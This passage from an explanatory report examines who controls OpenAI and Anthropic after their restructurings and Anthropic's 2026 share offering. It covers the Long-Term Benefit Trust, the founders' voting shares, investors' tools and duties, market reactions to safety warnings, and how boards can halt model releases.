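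The offering would also test the mission-only rule, because buyers may pay less for stock in a company whose directors must sometimes ignore their interests. Fried told Gioino that if the structure prevented a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. Investors would then have used the same leverage as SoftBank, and the outcome would again depend on the two attorneys general.

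OpenAI would have to explain the rule to investors before they bought shares. The Safety and Security Committee's powers apparently come in part from a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. The committee's power to halt the company's main product is almost certainly material, so the prospectus would need to describe what the committee can do.

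## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares are publicly traded?

Control of Anthropic is split between two groups. Trustees with no financial interest in the company elect most of its directors, and seven co-founders decide almost every other shareholder vote. The investors who bought stock in November 2026 cannot outvote either group.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has never been a nonprofit. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes it as a public benefit corporation from the start. It therefore began with no charitable assets, and no attorney general supervises its mission, whereas two supervise OpenAI's.

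The founders knew OpenAI's arrangement firsthand. Amodei wrote most of the OpenAI Charter while he worked there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not.

### The five share classes

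| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Any claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
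| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class A is the stock that trades on Nasdaq. Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that they would generally be unable to affect any shareholder vote or director election.

Class N shares carry the same financial rights as Class A shares but no votes. Amazon and Google hold Class N, so they own very large stakes but cannot vote on ordinary shareholder decisions. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and the buyer can vote them. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of the company, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

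Class T stock gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust its power over the board and no other power. The trustees cannot use the stock to vote on a merger or a shareholder proposal, and it has no expiration date.

Class F gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote even if Anthropic later issues billions of shares. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC and the majority decides, so four people can direct the whole 50.1%. If the founders cannot reach a majority, Founder LLC's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. Benjamin Mann, an early employee often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports.

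The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the Class F vote. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic but still control a majority of the general vote.

Employees receive Class E stock almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that their votes would break ties on some corporate issues. Class E votes may determine whether the Trust survives.

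### Who are the trustees?

The Trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

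The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, with no vote by shareholders or founders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangement is meant to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company so they can weigh the public's interests alongside investors'.

Anthropic also promised trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, was an AI safety researcher. None of the four in office in October made a career in the field, and thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That criticism has some merit, because experienced outsiders can choose capable directors but may have to rely on the company's own staff to tell them whether a safety argument is sound.

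Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They also cannot dismiss Amodei as chief executive, according to *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit). They can only elect directors who might dismiss him, and replace those who will not.

Directors chosen by the Trust have not held a steady majority on Anthropic's board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, said in 2026 that the Trust "kinda" elected most of the directors. Anthropic announced in April that appointing Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive, had given Trust-appointed directors a majority. Jay Kreps, one of those directors, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors whom the Trust had chosen and three whom it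 had not. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. So for at least four months, Amodei could have cast the deciding vote on a board that the Trust was supposed to control.

### Electing and removing directors

Suppose large investors want a new director who will push for faster releases. If the seat is one of the three that the Trust does not fill, Founder LLC decides who gets it, unless the founders cannot agree. Its 50.1% outvotes all other shareholders combined.

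Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock, the class that venture capital firms usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. The founders' votes now determine who fills that seat and the two that Dario and Daniela Amodei hold. Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but The Standard reports that Anthropic used an exemption for companies in which one holder elects most of the board.

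Suppose the investors want to remove a Trust-elected director because she voted to delay a profitable model. An honest vote to delay a model is not cause for removal, and only the trustees can remove her without cause. Shareholders as a whole can generally remove any director for cause, such as fraud, and Founder LLC's votes would decide the outcome.

The trustees can remove a director for being too cautious or too lax. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore have reason to listen to the trustees, who do not face annual election by shareholders.

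### Selling the company

A merger normally needs the board's approval and then a majority of the shareholders' votes. At Anthropic, the Trust elects most of the directors, and the shareholder vote depends on Founder LLC. Either the board or Founder LLC can therefore stop a sale, but the public shareholders cannot block or force one on their own.

The trustees have no vote on the merger itself, so they would have to act through the directors before the board signed. The charter in force before the listing gave them time to do so because, according to loops, it required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain transactions, including the transfer of a majority of its shares or of a sufficiently capable model.

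A buyer could try to bypass the board by offering to buy shares directly from the public. That would also fail without the founders' support, because a buyer who acquired every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any directors. Anthropic told investors that its structure could discourage unwanted mergers and tender offers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. As a result, shareholders might miss a chance to sell at a high price, but the public gains some protection against a buyer who wants Claude but not the safety commitments.

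### Ending the Trust

When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, it also gave shareholders a way to override it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to change the Trust's powers substantially. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders, or with the directors until the Trust gained the power to elect a board majority. A supermajority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, which the article calls "a kind of failsafe."

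Earlier reports put the required supermajority at 85% of the voting power. That figure predates the new share classes, and the current threshold depends on the terms that took effect with the listing. If the rule still counted general voting power, Class F would prevent outside investors from reaching 85% by themselves, since all Class A shares together carry only 49.9%. With Founder LLC's support, they would still need 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

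thezvi reads the new rules differently. He concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust together, which would mean that they do not need outside investors at all. The special votes for employees make sense on this reading, because the founders could not act against the trustees without persuading a second group. If he is right, the people whom the trustees oversee can also end the trustees' power.

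The rules have been hard to check because important parts were private. Before the listing, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. The power to dissolve the Trust was therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic also had not published a separate voting agreement, which might have required the Trust to appoint directors in a particular way.

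If the Trust ended, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit corporation statute. The Standard reports that Anthropic's arrangements would still hold directors to the company's public benefit purpose even if its Class T stock passed to someone not committed to the mission. But whoever elects the directors will influence how they balance that purpose against profit.

### When does the founders' control end?

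The founders' control has no fixed end date. Class F disappears only once Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If exactly three remain, two of them can direct 50.1% of the vote.

Class E expires at the same time. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, so a new majority of shareholders could replace only some of the directors at each annual election. Public shareholders would elect the directors the Trust doesn't choose, while the Trust would keep its majority of the board. thezvi expects the trustees to run Anthropic from that point, though he thinks this will happen well after the period in which the company expects AI to transform the world. If so, the decisions that most worry the founders will depend mainly on their own judgment.

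### Fried and Reiter's case against unaccountable guardians

The usual worry about a body like the Trust, as in the theory of amoral drift, is that it will give in to pressure for profit and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that the members of such a body, whom they call "self-appointed mission guardians," may also do too much. These guardians choose their own successors and can put a social mission ahead of investors' wishes.

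Fried and Reiter argue that a company can reward its managers for higher profits, but nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to pay guardians for it. If investors cannot dismiss the guardians either, only the guardians' own judgment keeps them from making a serious mistake. The worst result, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble," is that guardians harm the investors and also set back their own mission.

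Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought it in 2000 and agreed to give it a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and "social mission," while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements privately.

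In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents of the decision boycotted Unilever, several American states sold its securities, and lawsuits followed in the United States and Israel. During the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned, and Unilever lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, which left the board with no way to stop the sales.

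The second example is the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors and also weakened the cause they meant to defend, because several of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors.

The two authors know of no companies like these except Anthropic. Foundations control some large businesses, such as the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, but the foundations' missions rarely conflict with profit. Patagonia, the clothing company, has a mission that could conflict with profit but no outside investors to object.

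### How strong is the evidence?

Two cases can show that guardians may do serious damage, but not how often they will. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

The fall in Unilever's market value during its long dispute with the Ben & Jerry's board is weak evidence that the dispute caused most of the loss. Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022, when investors learned of its failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

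In both failures, the guardians could start a fight but lacked the power to win it. Ben & Jerry's directors lost because Unilever controlled operations and could make its own deal with the licensee. OpenAI's directors lost because Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's employees. Someone who wants the mission to succeed could also conclude that guardians need more power, or better judgment about when to use it, rather than a mechanism for dismissing them.

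The departures from OpenAI may not have hurt its mission either. The public could gain if researchers who care about safety start careful companies, or lose if they speed up the race. Fried and Reiter's claim that the directors got the opposite of what they wanted is more convincing for Ben & Jerry's, where the directors had one specific aim and plainly failed to achieve it.

### The case for letting investors dismiss guardians

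Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of investors could end the Trust, a power they call a "kill switch." They argue that this power limits the damage the trustees can do. If the trustees backed a decision that would ruin the company for little public benefit, investors could remove them before the damage became permanent. The supermajority requirement would also protect the trustees from a few impatient shareholders.

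Investors may be more willing to fund a company with this protection, and an AI developer that cannot raise money has little influence over the technology. The two authors predict that few companies will again choose guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. Fortune (2026) reported that they considered Anthropic's model the better one, but not because it had solved the underlying conflict. They accept that the kill switch also makes the trustees less able to protect the public.

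*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the opposite criticism, that shareholders might be able to overrule or abolish the Trust easily, on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Shareholders have no reason to organize against a safety decision that costs them little. The Trust matters most when a decision would cost them hundreds of billions of dollars, but even a very large majority may then want to remove the trustees. Trustees who expect this may avoid the confrontation, and outsiders would never see that the shareholders' power had influenced them.

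This objection is strong against a permanent refusal to sell a profitable model, but weaker against a short delay. Organizing a shareholder vote takes time, and the directors might finish a month of repairs before investors could end the Trust. The trustees could also explain their reasons publicly, which OpenAI's board did not do well in 2023. But a trustee who wanted Anthropic to stop building more powerful models altogether would be in a much worse position, because every shareholder would have months to object.

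### Does the argument survive the new share structure?

Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, before the founders' special share existed, and assumed that investors could dismiss the guardians. If the vote to end the Trust now depends on the founders, ordinary investors have lost the protection that made the arrangement attractive to Fried and Reiter, and their position is closer to that of Ben & Jerry's investors.

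The founders are partly a new set of guardians. Anthropic's filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," and shareholders cannot vote them out of Founder LLC. Unlike the trustees, each founder would still have a fortune that depended on Anthropic's success, even after giving away 80% of his or her stock. The founders therefore have the financial incentive that Fried and Reiter find missing in guardians, but like other guardians, they are not accountable to investors.

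That incentive should reassure an investor who fears reckless sacrifice, but less so someone who fears the company will sacrifice too little, because founders who want to release a model could become the trustees' strongest opponents.

Suppose the Trust's four directors vote to dismiss Amodei because he insists on releasing a model they consider dangerous. If thezvi's reading is correct, the founders and employees could then vote to end the Trust. The founders would presumably elect replacements for its four directors, and the new board could reinstate Amodei. Employees could therefore reverse the board's decision by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's employees did.

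The employees might refuse to support ending the Trust. Their Class E votes depend mainly on stock they have pledged to charity, so the most influential voters would be people who have already given up much of their wealth. Some would side with the trustees if the danger were clear. But a charity also receives more when the stock is worth more, and employees may trust a chief executive they know over four trustees they have never met. If three of the seven founders also opposed ending the Trust, one more could prevent a majority.

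## What can investors do about a company they think too reckless or too cautious?

Anthropic's founders might one day vote to keep a chief executive whom the trustees want to remove, while a pension fund votes its shares for removal. The pension fund owes no duties to Anthropic or its other investors, so it may vote purely in its own interest. The founders do owe some duties, because they have more votes.

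Even a majority shareholder may usually vote as it likes. In *Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright* (1987), Curtiss-Wright owned 65% of an engineering company and bought out the other shareholders. A minority shareholder argued that Curtiss-Wright should have sought an outside buyer who would pay more. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a majority shareholder has no duty to sell its stock just because the minority would profit. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's founders may vote against a takeover because they distrust the buyer's safety record, however much the bid would pay the public shareholders.

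### What a controlling shareholder owes

A controlling shareholder that uses its votes to change how the company is run may not harm the company or its minority shareholders intentionally or through gross negligence. Vice Chancellor Laster applied this standard in *In re Sears Hometown* (2024) to Eddie Lampert, a hedge fund manager who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown. When a committee of directors planned to liquidate part of the business, Lampert removed two directors and rewrote the bylaws to block the plan. He met the standard because he honestly believed, after looking into it, that the plan would destroy value.

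Delaware's 2025 amendment narrowed these duties in three ways:

- **Carelessness.** A controlling shareholder no longer pays damages for breaching the duty of care.
- **Conflicts of interest.** For most deals that benefit the controlling shareholder, approval by either disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders now protects it from suit. The courts had required both. A deal that takes the company private still needs both.
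- **Who counts.** A minority holder now generally needs at least a third of the votes. In 2018 the Court of Chancery had let Tesla's shareholders argue that Musk controlled the company with 22.1%.

Founder LLC is probably a controlling shareholder under the new definition, since it casts most of the general vote and its members run Anthropic. The counterargument is that this vote fills only three of seven board seats. If the founders voted to end the Trust in order to save Amodei's job, a shareholder could sue them under *Sears Hometown*. The founders would probably win if they honestly believed the trustees were about to ruin the company, but a founder who voted only to keep his own position would have a much weaker defense.

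### Musk and Texas law

Musk holds more than 82% of SpaceX's votes, so he controls the company by any definition, but Texas law gives its other shareholders less protection. In *Ritchie v. Rupe* (2014), a widow who owned 18% of a family company complained that its directors had refused to meet people who might buy her stock. The Texas Supreme Court threw out a $7.3 million award and abolished minority shareholders' general right to sue the majority for oppression. Musk still owes duties as a director and officer, but a shareholder who sues over them must overcome the state's strict business judgment statute and may need to own 3% of the stock.

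A 2025 Texas law also lets a listed company based in the state restrict shareholder proposals. The company may require a proponent to hold $1 million or 3% of its voting stock for six months and to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. If SpaceX used this option, a proponent would have to solicit Musk to reach 67%.

Other companies are moving to Texas, often with the help of a large insider's votes. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) counts ten proposals to leave Delaware for Texas in 2026, up from none in 2025. At controlled companies that have sought to move to Texas or Nevada since 2024, the law firm estimates that outside shareholders cast only 30% of their votes in favor.

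### Votes and nonbinding proposals

Shareholders who dislike a company's approach to AI can vote against its directors or propose a resolution. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, someone who has owned $2,000 of stock for three years, or $25,000 for one, can make the company include a proposal in the voting materials it sends to all shareholders. Most proposals are only requests, because Delaware law leaves running the business to the board.

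Average support for shareholder proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote. Founders' votes push these averages down. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter article, recalculated Meta's results without Zuckerberg's shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), published by a seller of corporate filing data, recalculated Alphabet's results without its ten-vote shares. Both calculations assume that the insiders voted with the board. The Microsoft figure comes from the company's official results (Microsoft, 2025).

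| Company and meeting | Request | Support | Estimate without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
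| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data | 13.4% | No estimate; no founder bloc |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on AI data centers and climate targets | 18.4% | No estimate |
| Amazon, 2026 | Create a workers' advisory council on AI | 0.001% | No estimate |

The 2025 results were similar. The proposal on training data received 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet and 9.9% at Meta. Amazon's shareholders rejected all eight outside proposals that year, including one for stronger board oversight of AI's risks to human rights (GeekWire).

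No proposal in the table failed only because of insiders' votes. However, none of the proposals asked a company to delay a model or prepare for a catastrophe, and all the meetings took place before the summer's hacking incidents became public. The results are therefore weak evidence of how investors would vote on slowing down. Glass Lewis concludes that investors will not override a board on AI unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Alphabet's board could point to the Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025, although the committee met only once that year.

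A shareholder who thinks a company is too cautious can use the same procedure, but is no more likely to succeed. The closest example on these ballots, a proposal for Microsoft to report on the risk of censorship in generative AI, won 0.7% of the vote.

Low support does not prove that a shareholder proposal was wrong. Meta resisted proposals on children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. Three months earlier, a proposal to link executives' pay to child safety had received 3.4% of the vote, or 11.1% excluding Zuckerberg's votes.

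Votes against particular directors may worry a board more. At Alphabet, John Hennessy, who chairs the nominating committee, won 85% of the vote, but only an estimated 54% excluding shares that carry ten votes each. Anthropic's public shareholders can protest in the same way against the three directors they help elect. Most of them cannot use Rule 14a-8 until November 2027, when those who bought in the November 2026 offering will have owned the stock for a year.

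### The SEC's retreat

By then the rule may no longer exist. For decades the SEC's staff reviewed companies' requests to exclude particular proposals. The staff stopped reviewing most requests in November 2025 and has since decided to end the reviews entirely. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

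On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that Congress never gave it the authority to adopt the rule (SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026)). State law and each company's governing documents would then decide whether the company must include a shareholder's proposal in its voting materials. Where neither required it, a shareholder could still raise the matter at the meeting but would generally have to prepare and send separate voting materials (Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026)). Management could also vote the proxies it received on such a proposal, except those of shareholders who ticked a box to prevent it.

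A hedge fund with billions of dollars at stake could afford to run its own campaign for faster releases, but a church pension plan probably could not afford to run one for a report on AI safety.

The SEC has also made large asset managers more cautious about pressuring companies. Any investor with more than 5% of a listed company's voting stock must disclose it, and passive investors may use a short form. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that an investor who pressures management, for instance by making its vote for directors depend on a policy change, may lose the right to use the short form. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance.

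### Contracts and staged funding

Investors in private companies can bargain for powers that public shareholders lack. They commonly obtain regular financial reports and a veto over a sale of the company, changes to its charter, or new stock that ranks ahead of theirs. An investor does not take on fiduciary duties just by holding a veto. In *Superior Vision Services v. ReliaStar* (2006), the Court of Chancery held that a large shareholder does not become a controlling one merely by enforcing its contract.

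A cautious investor in OpenAI could ask to see outside evaluators' reports and to approve any weakening of the company's safety framework, while an impatient one could ask to approve long delays. A 2024 amendment to Delaware's corporation statute lets companies promise shareholders to seek their consent before taking specified actions, but such a promise cannot override the company's charter. OpenAI's charter requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, so the impatient investor's veto would probably be unenforceable on those issues. The cautious investor's veto would be easier to reconcile with the company's mission.

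These rights usually end when a company lists its shares. A listed company also may not give important information to selected investors unless it publishes the information or they agree to keep it confidential. An investor who accepts those terms cannot trade on what it learns. Even if Anthropic were willing to share unpublished test results, a shareholder who wanted them would therefore have to stop trading the stock.

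Paying in stages gives an investor more influence than paying everything at once. SoftBank, for example, made half of its planned investment depend on ending OpenAI's capped returns. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a nonbinding plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of computing capacity into use, which rewards OpenAI for expanding quickly. An investor could instead release each payment only after an independent evaluator had confirmed that the company's monitoring worked, though the company would have a financial reason to choose a lenient evaluator.

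A company with other sources of money can refuse such terms, and Anthropic no longer needs to accept many. It raised about $120 billion in its offering and the accompanying private sales, which left it with around $250 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going*.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Anthropic still depends on the companies that supply its computing power. Amazon and Google own nonvoting stock in it, and it planned private sales worth $26 billion alongside its public offering, to buyers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). Even without a vote on whether to delay a model, a supplier can refuse to sell the extra capacity needed to train the next one. Microsoft's offer of jobs and computers in November 2023 did more to bring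 Altman back to OpenAI than any shareholder vote could have.

Delaware law puts few limits on this power. Before 2025, shareholders could argue that a supplier with a modest stake and strong influence over the business was its controller. Under the definition of a controller adopted that year, an investor without votes can hardly qualify, however badly Anthropic needs its chips. Existing contracts restrict suppliers more, because a cloud company that cut off a customer without a contractual right would owe damages. Antitrust law might also restrict Google, which could be accused of trying to weaken a rival if it withheld computers from Anthropic in the name of safety.

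Suppliers have little commercial reason to ask for caution. They earn money on each additional data center and again if their shares rise. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year (The Business Times). These contracts put pressure on Anthropic to keep earning revenue, even if no supplier mentions its release schedule.

### Selling the stock

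Any shareholder in a public company can sell, but the buyer will usually be someone who worries less. In the model that Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales present in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the price drops a little when concerned investors sell, and less concerned investors buy. The company's behavior therefore changes less than if the concerned investors had stayed and voted. This finding is discouraging for Anthropic's shareholders because their votes cannot win.

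Selling shares works better for investors who want less caution than for those who want more. If delaying a model will reduce profits, even investors with no opinion about safety have a reason to sell, and the share price may fall sharply. Employees paid in stock then lose money and may blame the delay. Other investors have no financial reason to follow one who sells because the company is too reckless, unless the recklessness is likely to end in lawsuits. An index fund must hold whatever is in its index, so it cannot sell in protest.

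A falling share price also matters less to a company that has already raised its money. Mint cites a *Financial Times* analysis that a weak price may do little to change the priorities of Anthropic's management. OpenAI still has to sell stock, so a weak price would affect it more.

### What pension funds and asset managers owe their clients

Professional managers invest most of the money in the stock market on behalf of other people, and they owe those clients fiduciary duties of their own. ERISA, the federal law on private employers' pension plans, requires those who manage the plans' investments to act "solely in the interest" of plan members. The US Supreme Court held in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014) that this means members' financial interests. ERISA does not cover pension funds for state employees, but many states impose similar duties. Other asset managers must act in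 each client's best interest, and a client may agree to objectives besides profit.

A pension fund therefore may not give up its members' money to protect strangers, but it may accept a loss on one stock to protect the rest of its portfolio. Suppose a fund has $200 billion, including $2 billion in an AI developer, and a safety delay would lower the developer's value by 1%, costing the fund $20 million. Suppose the delay would also reduce by 0.1 percentage point the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a fifth of the fund's other investments. That reduction is worth about $40 million to the fund, so it should want the delay.

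The developer's directors need not consider that gain, as the court held in the Meta case about diversified shareholders. The fund's managers may consider it, because the law judges their decisions by the whole portfolio. They would need evidence that the risk was real and that their pressure would reduce it. A manager who believed the developer was losing customers to unnecessary tests could just as properly press it to move faster.

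Two cases may discourage asset managers from trying to influence AI developers. In *Spence v. American Airlines* (2025), a federal judge in Texas held that the airline had breached its duty of loyalty to members of its retirement plan by letting BlackRock's environmental aims influence the plan's management. He awarded no damages because the members had not proved a loss. In an antitrust suit, Texas and several other states accuse BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of using their stakes in coal companies to reduce coal production. A judge let most of the claims proceed in August 2025. Asset managers who jointly pressed every AI developer to slow down could face a similar suit.

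### How investors reacted to the September warnings

Investors could react on Monday, September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. An index of chipmakers fell 6%, Nvidia fell 3.5%, and OpenAI's investor SoftBank fell as much as 13.2%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). Altman had also said OpenAI would not list its shares that year.

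Shares in some of the biggest spenders on AI rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that by late morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%. The Straits Times article reported that Meta was down about 1.4% in early trading. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centers and collect the profits from those they already had, while Nvidia would lose their orders.

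On this account, investors were working out who would gain or lose from a slowdown and gave little weight to the danger itself. An investor who owns mainly Alphabet might welcome a pause that an Nvidia investor would oppose. But one morning's share prices are weak evidence for this account, because oil had passed $108 a barrel and the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%, which could also have moved share prices.

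Many investors did not believe the warnings. Michael Burry, known for betting against the housing market before 2008, called them "hype and puffery" that disguised slowing growth. Luria pointed out that no company had announced a halt to training, and Deutsche Bank thought companies were unlikely to step back while their rivals continued.

### Did the warnings deter buyers of Anthropic's stock?

Anthropic expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each. It raised the price to $83 because demand was strong, and increased the base offering from 825 million shares to the 980 million that Anthropic (2026) announced. The stock closed its first day at $97.17, up 17%. About 60% of the firms that asked for shares at the offering price got none, and BlackRock got about half of the $10 billion it wanted, according to Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut*.

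Warnings of catastrophe and a promise to slow down did not prevent Anthropic's stock offering from becoming the largest in history. Both the prospectus and the essay had warned the buyers. On the day trading began, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident in their safety. He told CNBC that a company able to drive at 200 miles an hour might choose 90 for now (Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*).

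The warnings may have affected the sale price, but nobody can measure the effect because no similar company sold stock that month without such warnings. They might have lowered the price, or raised it if investors took them as proof of how powerful the product was. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had predicted in June that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called the company's voting structure "deviously self-serving" and wanted a much larger discount for it. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, publicly urged caution before the offering.

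Investors may have been eager to buy Anthropic's stock even if they thought the danger was large. Someone who thought that AI might well destroy humanity would have no financial reason to avoid Anthropic in particular, since every other investment would become worthless too. The stock pays off only if the catastrophe does not happen, so a rational buyer prices it on that assumption. Investors' decisions to buy therefore don't show whether they think the company is safe enough.

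The first-day gain is even weaker evidence. Since 1980, new American listings have risen by an average of nearly a fifth on their first day, according to figures kept by Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, so a 17% gain was ordinary. The offering also covered only about 6% of the company, which made the shares scarce.

The gain had disappeared by November 24, the fourth day of trading, when the stock closed at $81.91, below the offering price (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*). Blaming the warnings for the fall would be just as wrong, because technology stocks were dropping generally and some employees had been free to sell about 300 million shares from the first day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* does not list human extinction among analysts' worries, which were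 high valuations, the cost of data centers, sales by insiders and competition from cheaper models.

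## Can a board stop a model from being released?

A board can stop any release, even without proof that the model is dangerous, because it directs the company's business, and that includes deciding what to sell.

Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On Anthropic's board of seven, three directors could halt a release if only four attended the meeting. They could also order the company to withdraw a model already on sale, although customers with contracts might claim damages. They could not recall a model once the company had published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) for anyone to download.

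An executive who released the model anyway would be disobeying a lawful instruction, and the directors could dismiss him even if he owned most of the company. Eric Klaassen was chief executive and majority shareholder of Allegro Development, a software company. In 2012 the other directors dismissed him at a regular board meeting without warning him. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court held that they owed him no advance notice, and that he had in any case accepted the dismissal before he challenged it.

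Directors can decide whether to release a model, but neither Delaware law nor California's SB 53 requires a board vote. The developers' own policies leave most release decisions to executives.

### Who decides at OpenAI?

OpenAI's executives decide first, and the board may reverse their decisions. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too.

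The framework dates from April 2025, six months before the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain points out that it doesn't mention the committee's move to the Foundation or the committee's power to stop a release. The framework also left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, which OpenAI intended to write before any model reached that level. OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical on September 1, 2026, before it had written the update, so it had to work out the safeguards as it went along.

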